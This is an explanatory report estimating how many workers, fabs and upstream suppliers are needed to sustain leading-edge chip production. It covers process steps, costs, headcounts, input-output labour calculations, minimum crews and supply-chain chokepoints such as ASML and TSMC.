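# How many people and facilities are needed to keep chip fabrication running

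## What chip production involves and what keeping it running means

Semiconductor fabrication is the manufacture of integrated circuits, or chips, on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Each wafer holds many chips, and the factories that process wafers are called fabs. A fab for the most advanced chips costs more than $20 billion and relies on firms in many countries for its machines, gases, chemicals and spare parts. There is no settled answer to how few people and plants could keep chip production going, partly because "keep going" can mean several different things.

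Governments and companies want to know how many people and facilities chip production needs because AI depends on advanced chips made in only a few places. They want to know how much of that supply a war or an earthquake could remove before production stopped. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) treats this bottleneck as a source of political power. People who study AI risk ask the same question because AI systems could outlast their human workforce only if machines took over its jobs. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has called for a count of the humans AI depends on.

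### From quartz to a finished accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, sold in one package with its own fast memory. Its silicon starts as quartz, which is silicon dioxide. Heating quartz with carbon in a furnace removes the oxygen. Chemical plants turn the crude silicon into a gas, distil it, and deposit it as polysilicon, a solid pure enough for electronics. Crystal growers melt the polysilicon in a crucible of very pure quartz and draw out a single cylindrical crystal, called an ingot. They slice the ingot into wafers, 300 millimetres across for a modern fab, and polish them until the remaining surface defects measure fractions of an atom, according to Arena's *Teaching Sand to Think*.

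Inside the fab, the wafer goes through much the same cycle many times. One machine deposits a thin film of insulator, semiconductor or metal. Another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects one layer of the circuit pattern onto it through a mask. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching tool removes the film under the gaps. For the transistor layers, an implanter shoots boron or phosphorus atoms into the wafer, which determine where current can flow. Polishing flattens the surface for the next layer. The wafer is cleaned and measured repeatedly between steps, since a fault in an early layer can ruin everything above it.

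ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a primer from the Dutch maker of lithography machines, groups chip production into six stages, including packaging. This is a fair list of the kinds of work, but it doesn't show how often they are repeated. According to slides from Applied Materials, an American maker of fab tools, a leading-edge chip takes about 2,000 process steps, 500 of them for the transistor alone, and has 15 layers of copper wiring on top. The next AI processors will involve even more repetition, with over 300 billion transistors and more than 20 wiring layers, according to Applied Materials' *The Angstrom Era Explained*.

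The processor is only part of the accelerator. Other fabs, usually owned by other companies, make memory chips by a similar cycle. Machines there thin the memory wafers, run vertical connections through them and stack the chips eight or more high to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging then places the HBM stacks beside the processor on a shared base with very fine wiring, so that they work as one unit. Manufacturers test at several points because one bad memory stack can waste a good processor. Probes check each chip before a saw cuts the wafer apart, and testers check the finished package.

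These stages rarely happen at the same site. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, has a new fab in Arizona. The fab's first batch of chips, for Nvidia, Apple and AMD, went to Taiwan for advanced packaging, TrendForce reported. Production can involve steps in more than five countries and three or more shipments, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*.

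### Cycle time, cleanrooms, yield and nodes

Making a finished wafer takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) figures reported by EMSNow. The trade association ECIA estimates that assembly and test add another four to eight weeks, so a customer can wait half a year for a chip. Bits&Chips' *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* gives 120 days in the fab as typical for the newest generation. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, aims to cut this to 50 days, and to 15 for urgent lots. Such a large reduction is conceivable because, according to EmbeddedRelated, wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting for machines.

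Because wafers wait in queues, output figures can take months to show a breakdown. By Little's law, the number of items inside a process equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the time they stay. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and takes four months to finish each one has about 200,000 unfinished wafers inside it. If deliveries of blank wafers stopped and everything else carried on, the fab would keep producing finished wafers for about four months.

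All of this happens in a cleanroom, where the air is constantly filtered because a speck of dust larger than the circuit features can ruin a chip. The international standard allows a class 5 cleanroom at most 3,520 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre, compared with 35 million for class 9, which is roughly ordinary room air. Quartz (2026) puts the building at 20 to 30 percent of a plant's cost, and close to two-thirds of the building cost goes on services such as air handling, exhaust and ultrapure water. These systems need staff even when the plant isn't processing wafers.

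Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Over 2,000 steps, small error rates compound. If each step spared 99.9 percent of the chips, and errors struck independently, only about 14 percent would survive to the end; at 99.99 percent per step the figure is 82 percent. Chip size matters too. The simplest textbook model is

Y = e^(−A·D)

where A is the area of the chip and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 90 percent, and a big AI processor of eight square centimetres has a yield of 45 percent. (Manufacturers rescue many of the damaged big ones by switching off the faulty parts.) Engineers raise yield by running wafers, finding out what failed and adjusting. The steps interact, which makes this slow, and a good deal of the skill is tacit knowledge: workers have it but have never written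 it down.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as 3 nm. A smaller number means denser circuits, but it is no longer a standard measurement. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, TSMC, Intel and Samsung each use "2 nm" for a different combination of transistor and wire spacings. The consulting firm BCG estimates that each major node adds 5 to 15 percent more mask layers, and every extra layer requires more steps, tools and cleanroom space, and presumably more people.

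### What a leading-edge fab costs and how long it takes to build

The consultancy IBS estimates that a 2 nm fab with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion, $8 billion more than a 3 nm fab, according to Morphy's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* gives $28 to $30 billion for the same capacity, up from roughly $16 billion at 5 nm, though it presents the upward trend as more reliable than the exact figures. TSMC's plans imply a similar cost of $25 billion or less per plant. In July 2026 the company committed another $100 billion to Arizona, and its chairman, C. C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that this would probably mean four or more additional fabs, counting packaging plants.

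Most of the money spent on a fab buys machines. A fab costs over $20 billion, of which the facility accounts for $4 to $6 billion, according to figures from the fab builder Exyte reported in Semiconductor Digest. Its cleanroom can cover 40,000 square metres and hold 2,000 process tools, each with about 50 connections for utilities such as power, gases and water. A central utility plant, electrical substations and a wastewater treatment works surround the cleanroom, according to the industry association SEMI.

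Building times vary a lot by country. Exyte puts the time from permitting and design to the first wafers at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, and cites one very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20. A Center for Security and Emerging Technology study of about 635 fabs from 1990 to 2020 found an average of 682 days, about 22 months, from the start of construction to production, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*.

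A fab that has produced its first wafers is still some way from full output. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". Rapidus is a good test of that because it has made speed its selling point. According to Converge Digest, it broke ground in September 2023 and started its first wafer lot in June 2025, but it doesn't plan to begin mass production until 2027. TSMC now expects a wholly new node, where it must also develop the technology, to take five to seven years. Anyone who lost a leading-edge fab would have to rely on the remaining fabs for three to five years.

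### Short-run operation, replacement production and expansion

Short-run operation means running existing fabs on existing stocks and spare parts. It mainly requires the direct workforce, meaning the people who work in the fabs, including contractors. TSMC's Arizona site has had one fab in volume production since late 2024 and has built a second, which should start producing in 2027. The site employs just over 3,500 people, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. Some of them are surely preparing the second fab, so the first needs fewer than 3,500 of TSMC's own staff, plus contractors. TSMC expects 6,000 direct jobs across the first three Arizona fabs, an average of 2,000 each. One fab therefore needs a few thousand people for as long as the stocks last. Fabs elsewhere have little spare capacity to use in the meantime. During the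 2021 chip shortage, the world's fabs ran at over 95 percent of capacity, and the industry regards 80 percent as full, according to SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022).

Replacement production is making enough chips, tools and materials to replace whatever wears out, indefinitely. The workforce it needs therefore also includes the people upstream who supply the tools, materials, energy and transport that fabs use. If each tool in the fab with 2,000 tools lasted 20 years, the fab would wear out 100 tools a year. That is a small order, but the tools are of many different kinds, and filling it means keeping open the factories that build each kind, along with the suppliers of their lenses, pumps and valves. Some of those suppliers have no competitor, so losing one could hold up the rest. Most of the people involved work outside fabs, and their number has little to do with the number working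 in the fab.

Expansion means producing more than replacement requires, including new fabs and new tools. Exyte estimates that building one fab takes 30 to 40 million work-hours. At 2,000 hours a year per person, that is 15,000 to 20,000 person-years, about as much labour as a staff of 2,000 would put into running the fab for eight to ten years. Toolmakers would also have to deliver 2,000 machines in two or three years, while replacement alone would require 100 a year. A new fab also needs people who already know the process. Tom's Hardware reported that Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn IBM's 2 nm technology before Rapidus had made any wafers of its own.

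Published job figures tend not to separate these levels. TSMC's Arizona page lists "tens of thousands of construction and supplier jobs" in addition to the 6,000 direct ones. The construction jobs are for expansion and end when the building is done, but at least some of the supplier jobs would have to continue permanently.

### Which chips, how many and for how long

Someone who would accept any working processor could do without the most difficult parts of the industry. Going back six nodes, at BCG's rate of 5 to 15 percent per node, would cut the number of mask layers by between a quarter and a little over half. Equipment needs would fall further. The finest patterns require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light on machines that only ASML sells, but TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without it. Older chips do less computing per unit of electricity, however, and a large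 AI model might need so many of them that running it would be impractical. Nodes between the oldest and the newest are also an option, and even TSMC, the industry leader, earns most of its wafer revenue from nodes older than its newest. In the second quarter of 2026, 2 nm brought in 3 percent of that revenue, while 3 nm and 5 nm together brought in 63 percent.

The number of chips needed probably matters less than one would expect. A fleet of a million accelerators, each with two large processor chips and a working life of five years, would need 400,000 good replacement chips a year. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 chips of that size, and at the 45 percent yield from the example above, 27 of them work. The fleet would then need around 15,000 processor wafers a year, or about 1,200 a month, which is a fortieth of the capacity of the $28 billion fab (memory would need its own wafers).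 But a fab with a fortieth of the output would need more than a fortieth of the tools and staff, because it would still need at least one of every kind of machine and someone who could repair each of them. Below a certain volume, the tools and staff required stop shrinking, and the question is difficult mostly because that minimum is hard to determine.

The five-year life in that example is a guess. Marciniak notes that AI accelerators depreciate quickly, but this is partly for the commercial reason that better ones come out. An operator with no prospect of better chips would run the old ones until they broke.

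The people needed to keep chip production running depend on how long it must continue. For a week, it needs operators and maintenance technicians. Over some months it also needs chemical and gas suppliers, then makers of spare parts, and over decades it needs the makers of the tools. By then the original workers have retired, so a human workforce also needs teachers, and everyone needs food and housing. Company headcounts don't include the people who provide this support.

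### The kinds of evidence

Nobody can remove people from the chip industry until it stops to see how many it needs, so the evidence is piecemeal. Headcounts are the easiest evidence to find, but they overstate what bare operation would take because they include the many people who work on growth, sales and the next process node. Supply-chain maps count plants and firms and show the chokepoints, which are stages that depend on one or very few suppliers. They are weaker evidence about who else could learn to supply a part.

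Disruptions come closest to an experiment. When a war cuts off a gas or a lockdown keeps workers at home, we can see how long stocks last and which absences stop the line, though usually with the rest of the world intact and able to help. Very small fabs and countries cut off from trade provide measured sizes of operations that did produce chips, nearly always at old nodes and often with imported machines. Automation records show which tasks in a fab already happen without people. For a system with no people at all, there are only design studies of factories that copy themselves. These studies estimate closure, the share of its own parts, materials or know-how that a production system can supply for itself.

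## How many people work in fabs and in the industries that supply them

TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's advanced processors and memory chips, and together employ a little over 200,000 people. TSMC, the largest of the three, had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, up from 83,825 a year earlier. Samsung's chip division had 78,064 in Korea, according to Samsung Electronics' *2025 4Q Interim Report*, plus others at its overseas fabs. Financial News (2026) reported that SK hynix, a Korean memory company and the biggest supplier of HBM, had about 34,500.

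All three counts include research and sales staff but leave out people who work on site for another employer. Samsung Electronics lists 44,439 such workers in Korea but doesn't say how many work at chip plants. The chip division has 61 percent of the company's Korean staff, so a proportional share of these workers would be about 27,000. TSMC used more than 1,800 outside staff in 2025 for physical security alone.

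Some of the employees are there because the companies are growing. According to Asia Business Daily, SK hynix hired 3,201 people in 2025, when staff turnover at its Korean sites was 0.9 percent. Replacing the people who left would have taken about 310 hires. Turnover is low partly because chip workers are young (the average age at TSMC is 36). But in the long run, a workforce of 34,500 with 35-year careers would need about 1,000 recruits a year.

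Toolmakers are smaller, but there are more of them. ASML has roughly 44,000 employees, and the next four, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, have something like 90,000 in total. Toolmakers also buy parts from other firms. ASML alone had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

Estimates of the world total are rougher. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, put the American industry at about 345,000 workers in 2023. A narrower count, of people who fabricate chips or build the specialised machinery, is 236,000. The United States did 12 percent of the world's wafer fabrication that year. If other countries used as many people for the same amount of fabrication, the narrower count would be about two million worldwide. This is too high for fabrication and tools alone, since American toolmakers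 sell to fabs everywhere, but it is close to the consultancy Deloitte's widely quoted figure of just over two million for the whole industry in 2021.

### Who staffs a fab, and in how many shifts

About half of TSMC's employees are what the company calls professionals, mostly engineers. Another 28 percent are technicians, 13 percent are assistant engineers or clerical staff, and 11 percent are managers. American fabs have a different mix because TSMC's figures include its research organisation. According to Karsten and Koslosky, 39 percent of workers in American fabs are scientists and engineers, who design the process steps and work out why they fail, and nearly half are technicians, who install, calibrate and repair the tools.

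An Arizona fab with the 2,000 direct jobs TSMC expects would have about 780 engineers and scientists, 950 technicians, and 270 managers and others if its jobs followed the American mix. The technicians include operators, who load and run the machines, because the published categories don't reliably separate the two.

TSMC's largest Taiwanese sites, Fabs 12, 14, 15 and 18, offer a check on this. Their combined capacity is over 13 million wafers, presumably per year. Even if everyone at TSMC worked at those four sites, there would be seven people per thousand wafers of annual capacity. At that ratio, a fab starting 50,000 wafers a month would have about 4,200 people, 1,150 of them technicians. The real number must be lower because TSMC has many other sites, although the four also make older chips that take less work per wafer. A few thousand people per large fab, around a thousand of them technicians,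 seems about right.

Far fewer are in the building at any one time. A fab runs all 8,760 hours of the year and a full-time employee works about 2,000, so keeping one post filled takes 4.4 people before allowing for training or absence. TSMC gives its staff an average of 90 hours of training a year. Subtracting that and three weeks for leave and illness leaves about 1,790 hours, which raises the number to 4.9, or about five people per post. If all 950 technicians worked shifts, 190 would be on duty at a time, or one for every ten tools in a fab with 2,000.

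The factor of five reflects normal working hours, and it could fall in an emergency. Two people can keep a post filled if each works twelve hours every day. The same 190 posts would then need 380 technicians, who could probably keep up those hours only for weeks. Most engineers work days, and many of them could stay at home for a short time, until the yield dropped and they were needed again.

### Labour's share of the cost

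Pay and benefits at TSMC averaged about $136,000 per person in 2025, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. For 90,557 people that is $12.3 billion, or 10 percent of TSMC's roughly $122 billion in revenue. About half of that revenue is operating profit, so labour makes up about a fifth of operating costs.

Labour's share of costs looks lower at Samsung. Its chip division had revenue of 130.1 trillion won and an operating profit of 24.9 trillion, so its costs were 105.2 trillion. Average pay across Samsung in Korea was 158 million won. If that also holds for chip staff, the division's Korean payroll was 12.3 trillion won, or 12 percent of its costs. Wages at the overseas fabs would add a little. Both estimates cover whole businesses, and labour's share is probably lower still in a single leading-edge fab, because the machines lose value quickly and most of the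 researchers work elsewhere.

The other 80 to 90 percent of the cost goes mainly on tools, materials, power and services. Other companies' workers produce those, so making chips takes more labour than the chipmakers' own staff provide.

### Counting the people upstream

Economists count those workers with input-output analysis, a method that Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. It starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. The labour behind a given amount of final output is

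total labour = l(I − A)⁻¹y

Here y lists the goods that final users want, in this case chips. Each column of A, the table of purchases, shows how much an industry buys from each of the others to make one unit of output. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and l lists the workers each industry employs per unit of output.

Industries must produce enough for each other (Ax) and for final users (y), so total output is x = Ax + y. Solving for x gives (I − A)⁻¹y, and multiplying by l converts that output into jobs, which gives the formula. The inverse equals the infinite sum I + A + A² + A³ + ⋯. The first term covers the chips themselves, the second covers what chipmakers buy, and the third covers what their suppliers buy. Later terms soon become tiny.

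This example uses made-up numbers for an economy with only two industries, chips and materials. Customers want $1 billion of chips, and chipmakers employ one person per $1 million of output, so filling those orders takes 1,000 fab workers. The fabs buy 30 cents of materials for each dollar of chips, and materials firms employ three people per $1 million of output, so this first round of purchases supports 900 jobs. The materials firms buy 20 cents of materials from one another and 5 cents of chips for each dollar of output, which adds 195 jobs. Adding up all the rounds gives 2,166 workers, more than half of them outside the fabs, although the fabs spend only 30 percent of their revenue on materials.

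The most serious gap in this method is that it omits capital goods. Standard tables count a lithography machine as investment, which is part of final demand (y), so the purchase doesn't appear in the fab's column of A. The calculation therefore includes the workers who supply the gas a tool consumes but not the workers who built the tool. This may be acceptable for short-run operation, but not for replacement production. The usual remedy is to add the machinery that wears out each year to the purchases in A.

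Making replacement tools for a fab can be roughly estimated to take nearly half as many workers as the fab itself employs. A $20 billion fab contains about $15 billion of tools. If they last 20 years, the fab has to replace $750 million of them a year. ASML sells about €740,000 of equipment per employee a year, and at that rate the replacements would take about 900 toolmaker jobs, compared with 2,000 jobs at the fab. This estimate doesn't include workers at the toolmakers' suppliers.

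The method also has smaller problems. Industry categories are broad, so ultrapure photoresist may share a row with house paint. National tables leave out labour abroad, and the chip industry buys a great deal abroad. Inputs are measured by price, so a $200 valve made in only one factory barely affects A, even though the fab stops without it. And since every relationship in the table is a fixed proportion, halving y always halves the estimated labour.

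### Why job multipliers come out too high

Industry groups often present such results as a multiplier. According to Karsten and Koslosky, each job in the American chip industry creates an estimated 5.7 others, for a total of over 1.85 million jobs in 2020. That would seem to make the upstream workforce nearly six times as large as the direct one.

However, the 5.7 covers two kinds of jobs. Some are in the supply chain, such as at a firm that delivers solvents. Others, which economists call induced jobs, exist because chip workers and their suppliers spend their wages on restaurants, dentists and new kitchens. Induced jobs matter to a state government deciding whether to subsidise a fab, but most of them don't affect whether the fab can operate. For example, it could keep running if the local restaurants closed. The multiplier also reflects the jobs currently associated with the industry,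 and many of the people in them would find other work if the industry shrank.

A human workforce needs food, housing and doctors, so leaving out every induced job would go too far the other way. It makes more sense to count those needs separately, for a whole society, than to count whatever chip workers happen to buy. The 5.7 figure is too low in another respect, because it covers only American jobs and so excludes the people who build EUV machines in the Netherlands.

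### The workforce behind AI chips

For AI chips alone, the calculation is

direct jobs × AI's share of output × (1 + upstream jobs per direct job)

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor output in 2025, but over 90 percent of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the advanced packaging. The methodology for a related Epoch AI dataset gives slightly lower figures: about 10 percent for processors, 90 percent for HBM and 87 percent for packaging. Both sets of figures are based on estimates of chip sales and prices.

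No company publishes its headcount by product, so this estimate of direct jobs uses shares of revenue. TSMC earned about $63.5 billion from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025, by Epoch's figures. That is 52 percent of its revenue, and if the same share of its staff works on those wafers, they employ 47,000 people. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity at these nodes, so the world total would be around 52,000.

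The HBM market was worth about $35 billion, and SK hynix had revenue of roughly $2 million per employee, which implies 17,500 jobs. About 600,000 wafers went through advanced packaging, at $12,000 to $17,000 each. At TSMC's revenue of $1.35 million per employee, that implies 6,400 jobs.

| Component | Direct jobs worldwide | AI's share | Direct jobs for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | 52,000 | 12% | 6,200 |
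| HBM | 17,500 | 90% | 15,800 |
| Advanced packaging | 6,400 | 90% | 5,800 |
| Total | 75,900 | | 27,800 |

AI chips therefore accounted for about 28,000 direct jobs in 2025, more than half of them in memory. This total depends heavily on using a separate share for each component. Applying 12 percent to all three would give 9,000 jobs, and applying 90 percent would give 68,000. The memory figure is probably too high, because HBM sells at a premium and each worker on it brings in more revenue than average. The packaging figure is probably too low for the opposite reason.

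The number of upstream jobs is harder to estimate because Karsten and Koslosky don't split the 5.7 into supply-chain and induced jobs. If a third of them are in the supply chain, each direct job has about two upstream jobs behind it, and the total is 84,000 people. Counting all 5.7 gives 188,000. Both totals leave out the makers of servers, network equipment and power stations, and most of the labour that goes into capital goods.

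Spending on components suggests a similar distribution of work. Epoch AI separately estimates that the four designers spent a total of $52 billion on components in 2025. By the end of the year, memory accounted for 63 percent of the spending, packaging for 15 percent and processors for only 13 or 14 percent.

### Minimum crews

It doesn't follow that 28,000 people could make AI chips if everyone else in the industry went home. The 6,200 processor jobs are a share of the work in fabs that also make phone and laptop chips, and those fabs couldn't shrink in proportion if the other orders disappeared. A better description of a plant's labour is

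L = F + vQ

where Q is output, v is the extra labour for each additional wafer, and F is the minimum crew, the people a plant needs to produce anything at all. Input-output tables in effect set F to zero.

The fleet of a million accelerators in the previous section needed a fortieth of a large fab's output. A fortieth of 2,000 employees is 50. With five people to a post, ten would be on duty at a time. That is too few to assign even one person each to lithography, etching, deposition, implantation, polishing, cleaning, measurement, gases, water, power and computers, and several of these areas need more than one specialist.

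If the fab instead has 60 separate specialities and needs someone from each on duty at all times, F is 300. Output has then fallen by a factor of 40 but labour by a factor of less than seven, so each wafer takes six times as much work. The 60 is a guess, and F could be lower if some people can fill two posts, such as repairing both etchers and deposition tools, or if some specialists are on call and so don't need four colleagues to cover the other shifts. But if only one person has a skill the plant depends on, the plant will stop when that person is ill.

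The same thing happens upstream, where it is probably worse. ASML sold 535 machines in 2025, or one for every 82 employees. Scaled down proportionally, ASML would need only 82 people to supply one new machine a year, but they would have to deal with 5,100 suppliers. Even if only one supplier in ten were essential, there would be six for each employee, and each supplier would need its own minimum crew.

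Present staffing is above the minimum. In January 2026, after a record year, ASML announced that it would cut about 1,700 positions (Evertiq, *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook*, 2026). It wanted fewer leadership roles and simpler decision-making, but still planned to grow in manufacturing and customer support. The company evidently thought it could build more machines without those positions, though they were only about 4 percent of its staff.

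A skill also needs a minimum number of people to survive for decades. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross gives the example of a niche that needs 500 specialists. If each stays for 25 years, training 20 new ones a year would keep it going. If the training takes five years, there are 100 trainees at any time, plus their teachers and some allowance for dropouts. In chipmaking, some of the training happens on the job, and employers told a US government survey cited by Karsten and Koslosky that engineers new to the industry typically need one to two years of it. Three people with the right skills could keep a tool running for years but still be too few to train their successors reliably.

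### How many people a technological society needs

Stross used the example in a 2010 blog post, *Insufficient Data*, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. Stross estimates in the post that it would take between 100 million and one billion people to maintain the current level of technological civilisation. The upper figure is roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial parts of China. Stross reached the lower figure by considering specialities. Stross reckons that civil aviation alone may need half a million people, and then adds mining, refining, research and teaching.

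The figure of 100 million is a considered guess with no calculation behind it, and nobody seems to have done a proper calculation since. Chipmaking gives a rough check on it. If each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers could shrink to 100 workers, they would still employ 510,000 people, about as many as Stross allows for all of civil aviation. A society of 100 million has perhaps 50 million workers, so it could spare them. Many of the suppliers provide ordinary things like catering, which lowers the number. But the suppliers have suppliers too, and ASML makes only one of the many kinds of tool in a fab, which raises it.

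Stross's question also covers much more than chips. Maintaining the present level of civilisation means keeping airliners, cancer drugs and a wide choice of consumer goods. A society that only wanted to keep making processors could drop most of that, so the 100 million figure is not a lower limit for chip production.

The economist John Quiggin approaches the problem from history. John Q (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, points out that the OECD, a club of rich industrial countries, had fewer than a billion inhabitants until 1980. Apart from some raw materials, they produced nearly everything that a modern economy required. The post then makes a similar argument about the United States today. Quiggin takes its population as 400 million and trade as about 20 percent of its output, allows 100 million people abroad to produce its imports and another 100 million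 to supply those people, and arrives at 600 million. (The actual US population is nearer 340 million, which would lower the total.)

Quiggin's argument is good evidence that a billion people are enough for an industrial economy in general. As Quiggin says, the OECD figure is an upper bound, so a much smaller population might also be enough. The argument is weaker for leading-edge chips, because the chips the OECD made in 1980 took far fewer process steps. The 20 percent for trade also measures dependence by price, a weakness it shares with the input-output tables. Imports of EUV machines are a minute part of the American economy, but no amount of spare American labour could replace them quickly. A billion people would be enough for today's chips only if they included the few hundred thousand with the necessary skills.

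In *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (Marginal Revolution, 2010), the economist Tyler Cowen guesses that if the world had only one billion people, mostly from rich countries, they would be about 15 percent poorer than they are now. Poor countries supply raw materials and buy exports, and without those buyers the fixed costs of industry fall on fewer people. If the population shrank but kept its present mix of rich and poor, Cowen thinks maintaining living standards would take many more than a billion people.

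Small populations may also lose skills. *The Tasmania Effect* (Farrell 2010) connects Stross's question with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's work on cultural evolution. In their account, people copy difficult skills imperfectly, and a small isolated group has too few exceptional learners to make up for the losses, so its technology gets simpler over the generations. Farrell warns that this account seems to rest more on modelling than on direct evidence. Chipmakers' written records should slow the process, but they do little to preserve tacit knowledge.

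A commenter on Quiggin's post gives a much lower estimate, betting that 500,000 to one million people could support an advanced civilisation with the right automation and smaller-scale production. The commenter gives no breakdown, so there is little to check, but the gap between this estimate and Stross's 100 million comes mostly from different assumptions about how much work machines can take over. Stross would probably agree that automation is the important variable. In a conversation that Nick Beckstead recorded, he was highly sceptical that humans could colonise space, where a settlement would have to maintain its own industry, but thought it would be feasible with radical advances in AI or mind uploading. His estimate of 100 million is for human workers, who take years to train and eventually retire.

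## How many factories a leading-edge chip depends on

A supply chain with one plant for each essential job in making AI chips would have about 30 plants. This count excludes nearly all the firms that supply parts to the toolmakers. Adding even a tenth of the suppliers of one toolmaker, ASML, takes the total past 500. Several groups have mapped the chip supply chain, but none tried to find the smallest set of plants that would work, so their counts need some adjustment to estimate that minimum.

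### What the maps count

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) maps the industry for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. It divides the industry into seven sectors and then into kinds of chip, tool and material, with about 40 kinds of tool alone. It gives each country's market share, based on company accounts and industry data for 2019. It calls an item a chokepoint if advanced chips require it and only the United States and its allies make it. An item with ten suppliers in three allied countries is therefore still a chokepoint, because the purpose was to identify what China lacked.

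Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) found more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region has about 65 percent or more of world supply. At least 38 of these are kinds of equipment. American firms dominate 23 of them, Japanese firms 12, and European firms three, including EUV lithography. The count measures exposure to trouble in one region, but several competing firms with many factories can share that region's supply.

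A country's share also depends on whether it is measured by company headquarters or plant location. Khan and colleagues credit American companies with 33 percent of the fabrication sector, while the Boston Consulting Group study places about 12 percent of manufacturing capacity in the United States. Location is the right measure for counting plants, though headquarters are probably a better guide to who has the know-how.

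Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an online map from 2026, is more detailed. It shows 109 stages, 213 dependencies between them and 394 sites, and marks 32 of the stages as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the supply. However, it covers the supply chain from iron ore to chatbots, so some of its stages, such as submarine cables, are unrelated to making a chip.

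The map also gives each stage a risk score out of 100, using weights based on judgement. A stage gets 30 points for being a bottleneck, 25 for having a sole supplier, 15 for geographic concentration and up to 15 for the number of later stages that rely on it. The map's confidence rating for a stage is "high" if the stage has four or more independent sources. The map's references include the OECD's *Mapping the Semiconductor Value Chain* and reports from CSET and the Semiconductor Industry Association, so any agreement with the older maps isn't independent confirmation.

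### Stages with one to three suppliers

For a minimum count, the stages that matter most are those where a handful of companies supply nearly everything.

| Stage | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML only |
| Mirrors and other optics for EUV | Carl Zeiss SMT only |
| Lasers that drive the EUV light source | Trumpf |
| Blanks for EUV masks | Hoya and AGC |
| Multi-beam machines that write masks | IMS Nanofabrication and NuFlare |
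| Photoresist | Japanese firms, about 90 percent |
| Silicon wafers | Japanese firms, 56 percent in 2019 |
| Processors at 3 nm and 5 nm | TSMC, about 90 percent of capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Insulating film for chip packages | Ajinomoto, nearly all |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | Mostly TSMC |

Some of these are less concentrated than they look. Wafers also come from Taiwan, Europe and South Korea, each with 10 to 16 percent of the market in 2019. Globaia lists the Japanese company Shin-Etsu as a sole supplier of photoresist, but other Japanese firms such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo sell it too, so this can be right only for particular formulations. Globaia classes HBM and advanced packaging as capacity problems instead, with demand exceeding output and backlogs lasting years. More plants would fix that, and the existing suppliers know how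 to build them.

The packaging film comes from Ajinomoto, a food company best known for the seasoning MSG. The film insulates the layers of wiring in the base that a processor sits on. The market for it is small, and one supplier has been enough.

A small number of fabs produce virtually all high-end AI chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI. Barnett thinks a new way of making these chips without such fabs is unlikely soon, since manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Most of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity is at Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, and its first Arizona fab also makes chips of the 5 nm family. Fab 18 consists of several large buildings that TSMC added in phases, so the two sites count as two fabs or closer to ten, depending on how a fab is defined.

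Leading-edge chip production is spreading to more countries. In 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for processors below 10 nm, and South Korea had the other 8 percent. According to Converge Digest, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) forecasts that the United States will have 28 percent by 2032. The paper forecasts much less change among toolmakers. They are few and highly specialised, and they have less reason than materials suppliers to move close to new fabs. The new fabs will therefore mostly depend on the same toolmakers as the old ones.

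### How many machines ASML makes

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to the *Financial performance* section of its annual report. Forty-four were the standard type and four were the newer High NA type, which prints finer detail. In 2024, ASML sold 44 in total.

Other published figures count different things. ASML (2026) reported sales of 327 lithography machines for the year, 300 new and 27 used. Of these, 279 were older types that print with deep ultraviolet light. The headline figure of 535 systems used in the previous section also includes machines that measure and inspect wafers. ASML also ships some machines before final testing and doesn't record the sale until the customer accepts them, so shipments and sales in a given year can differ.

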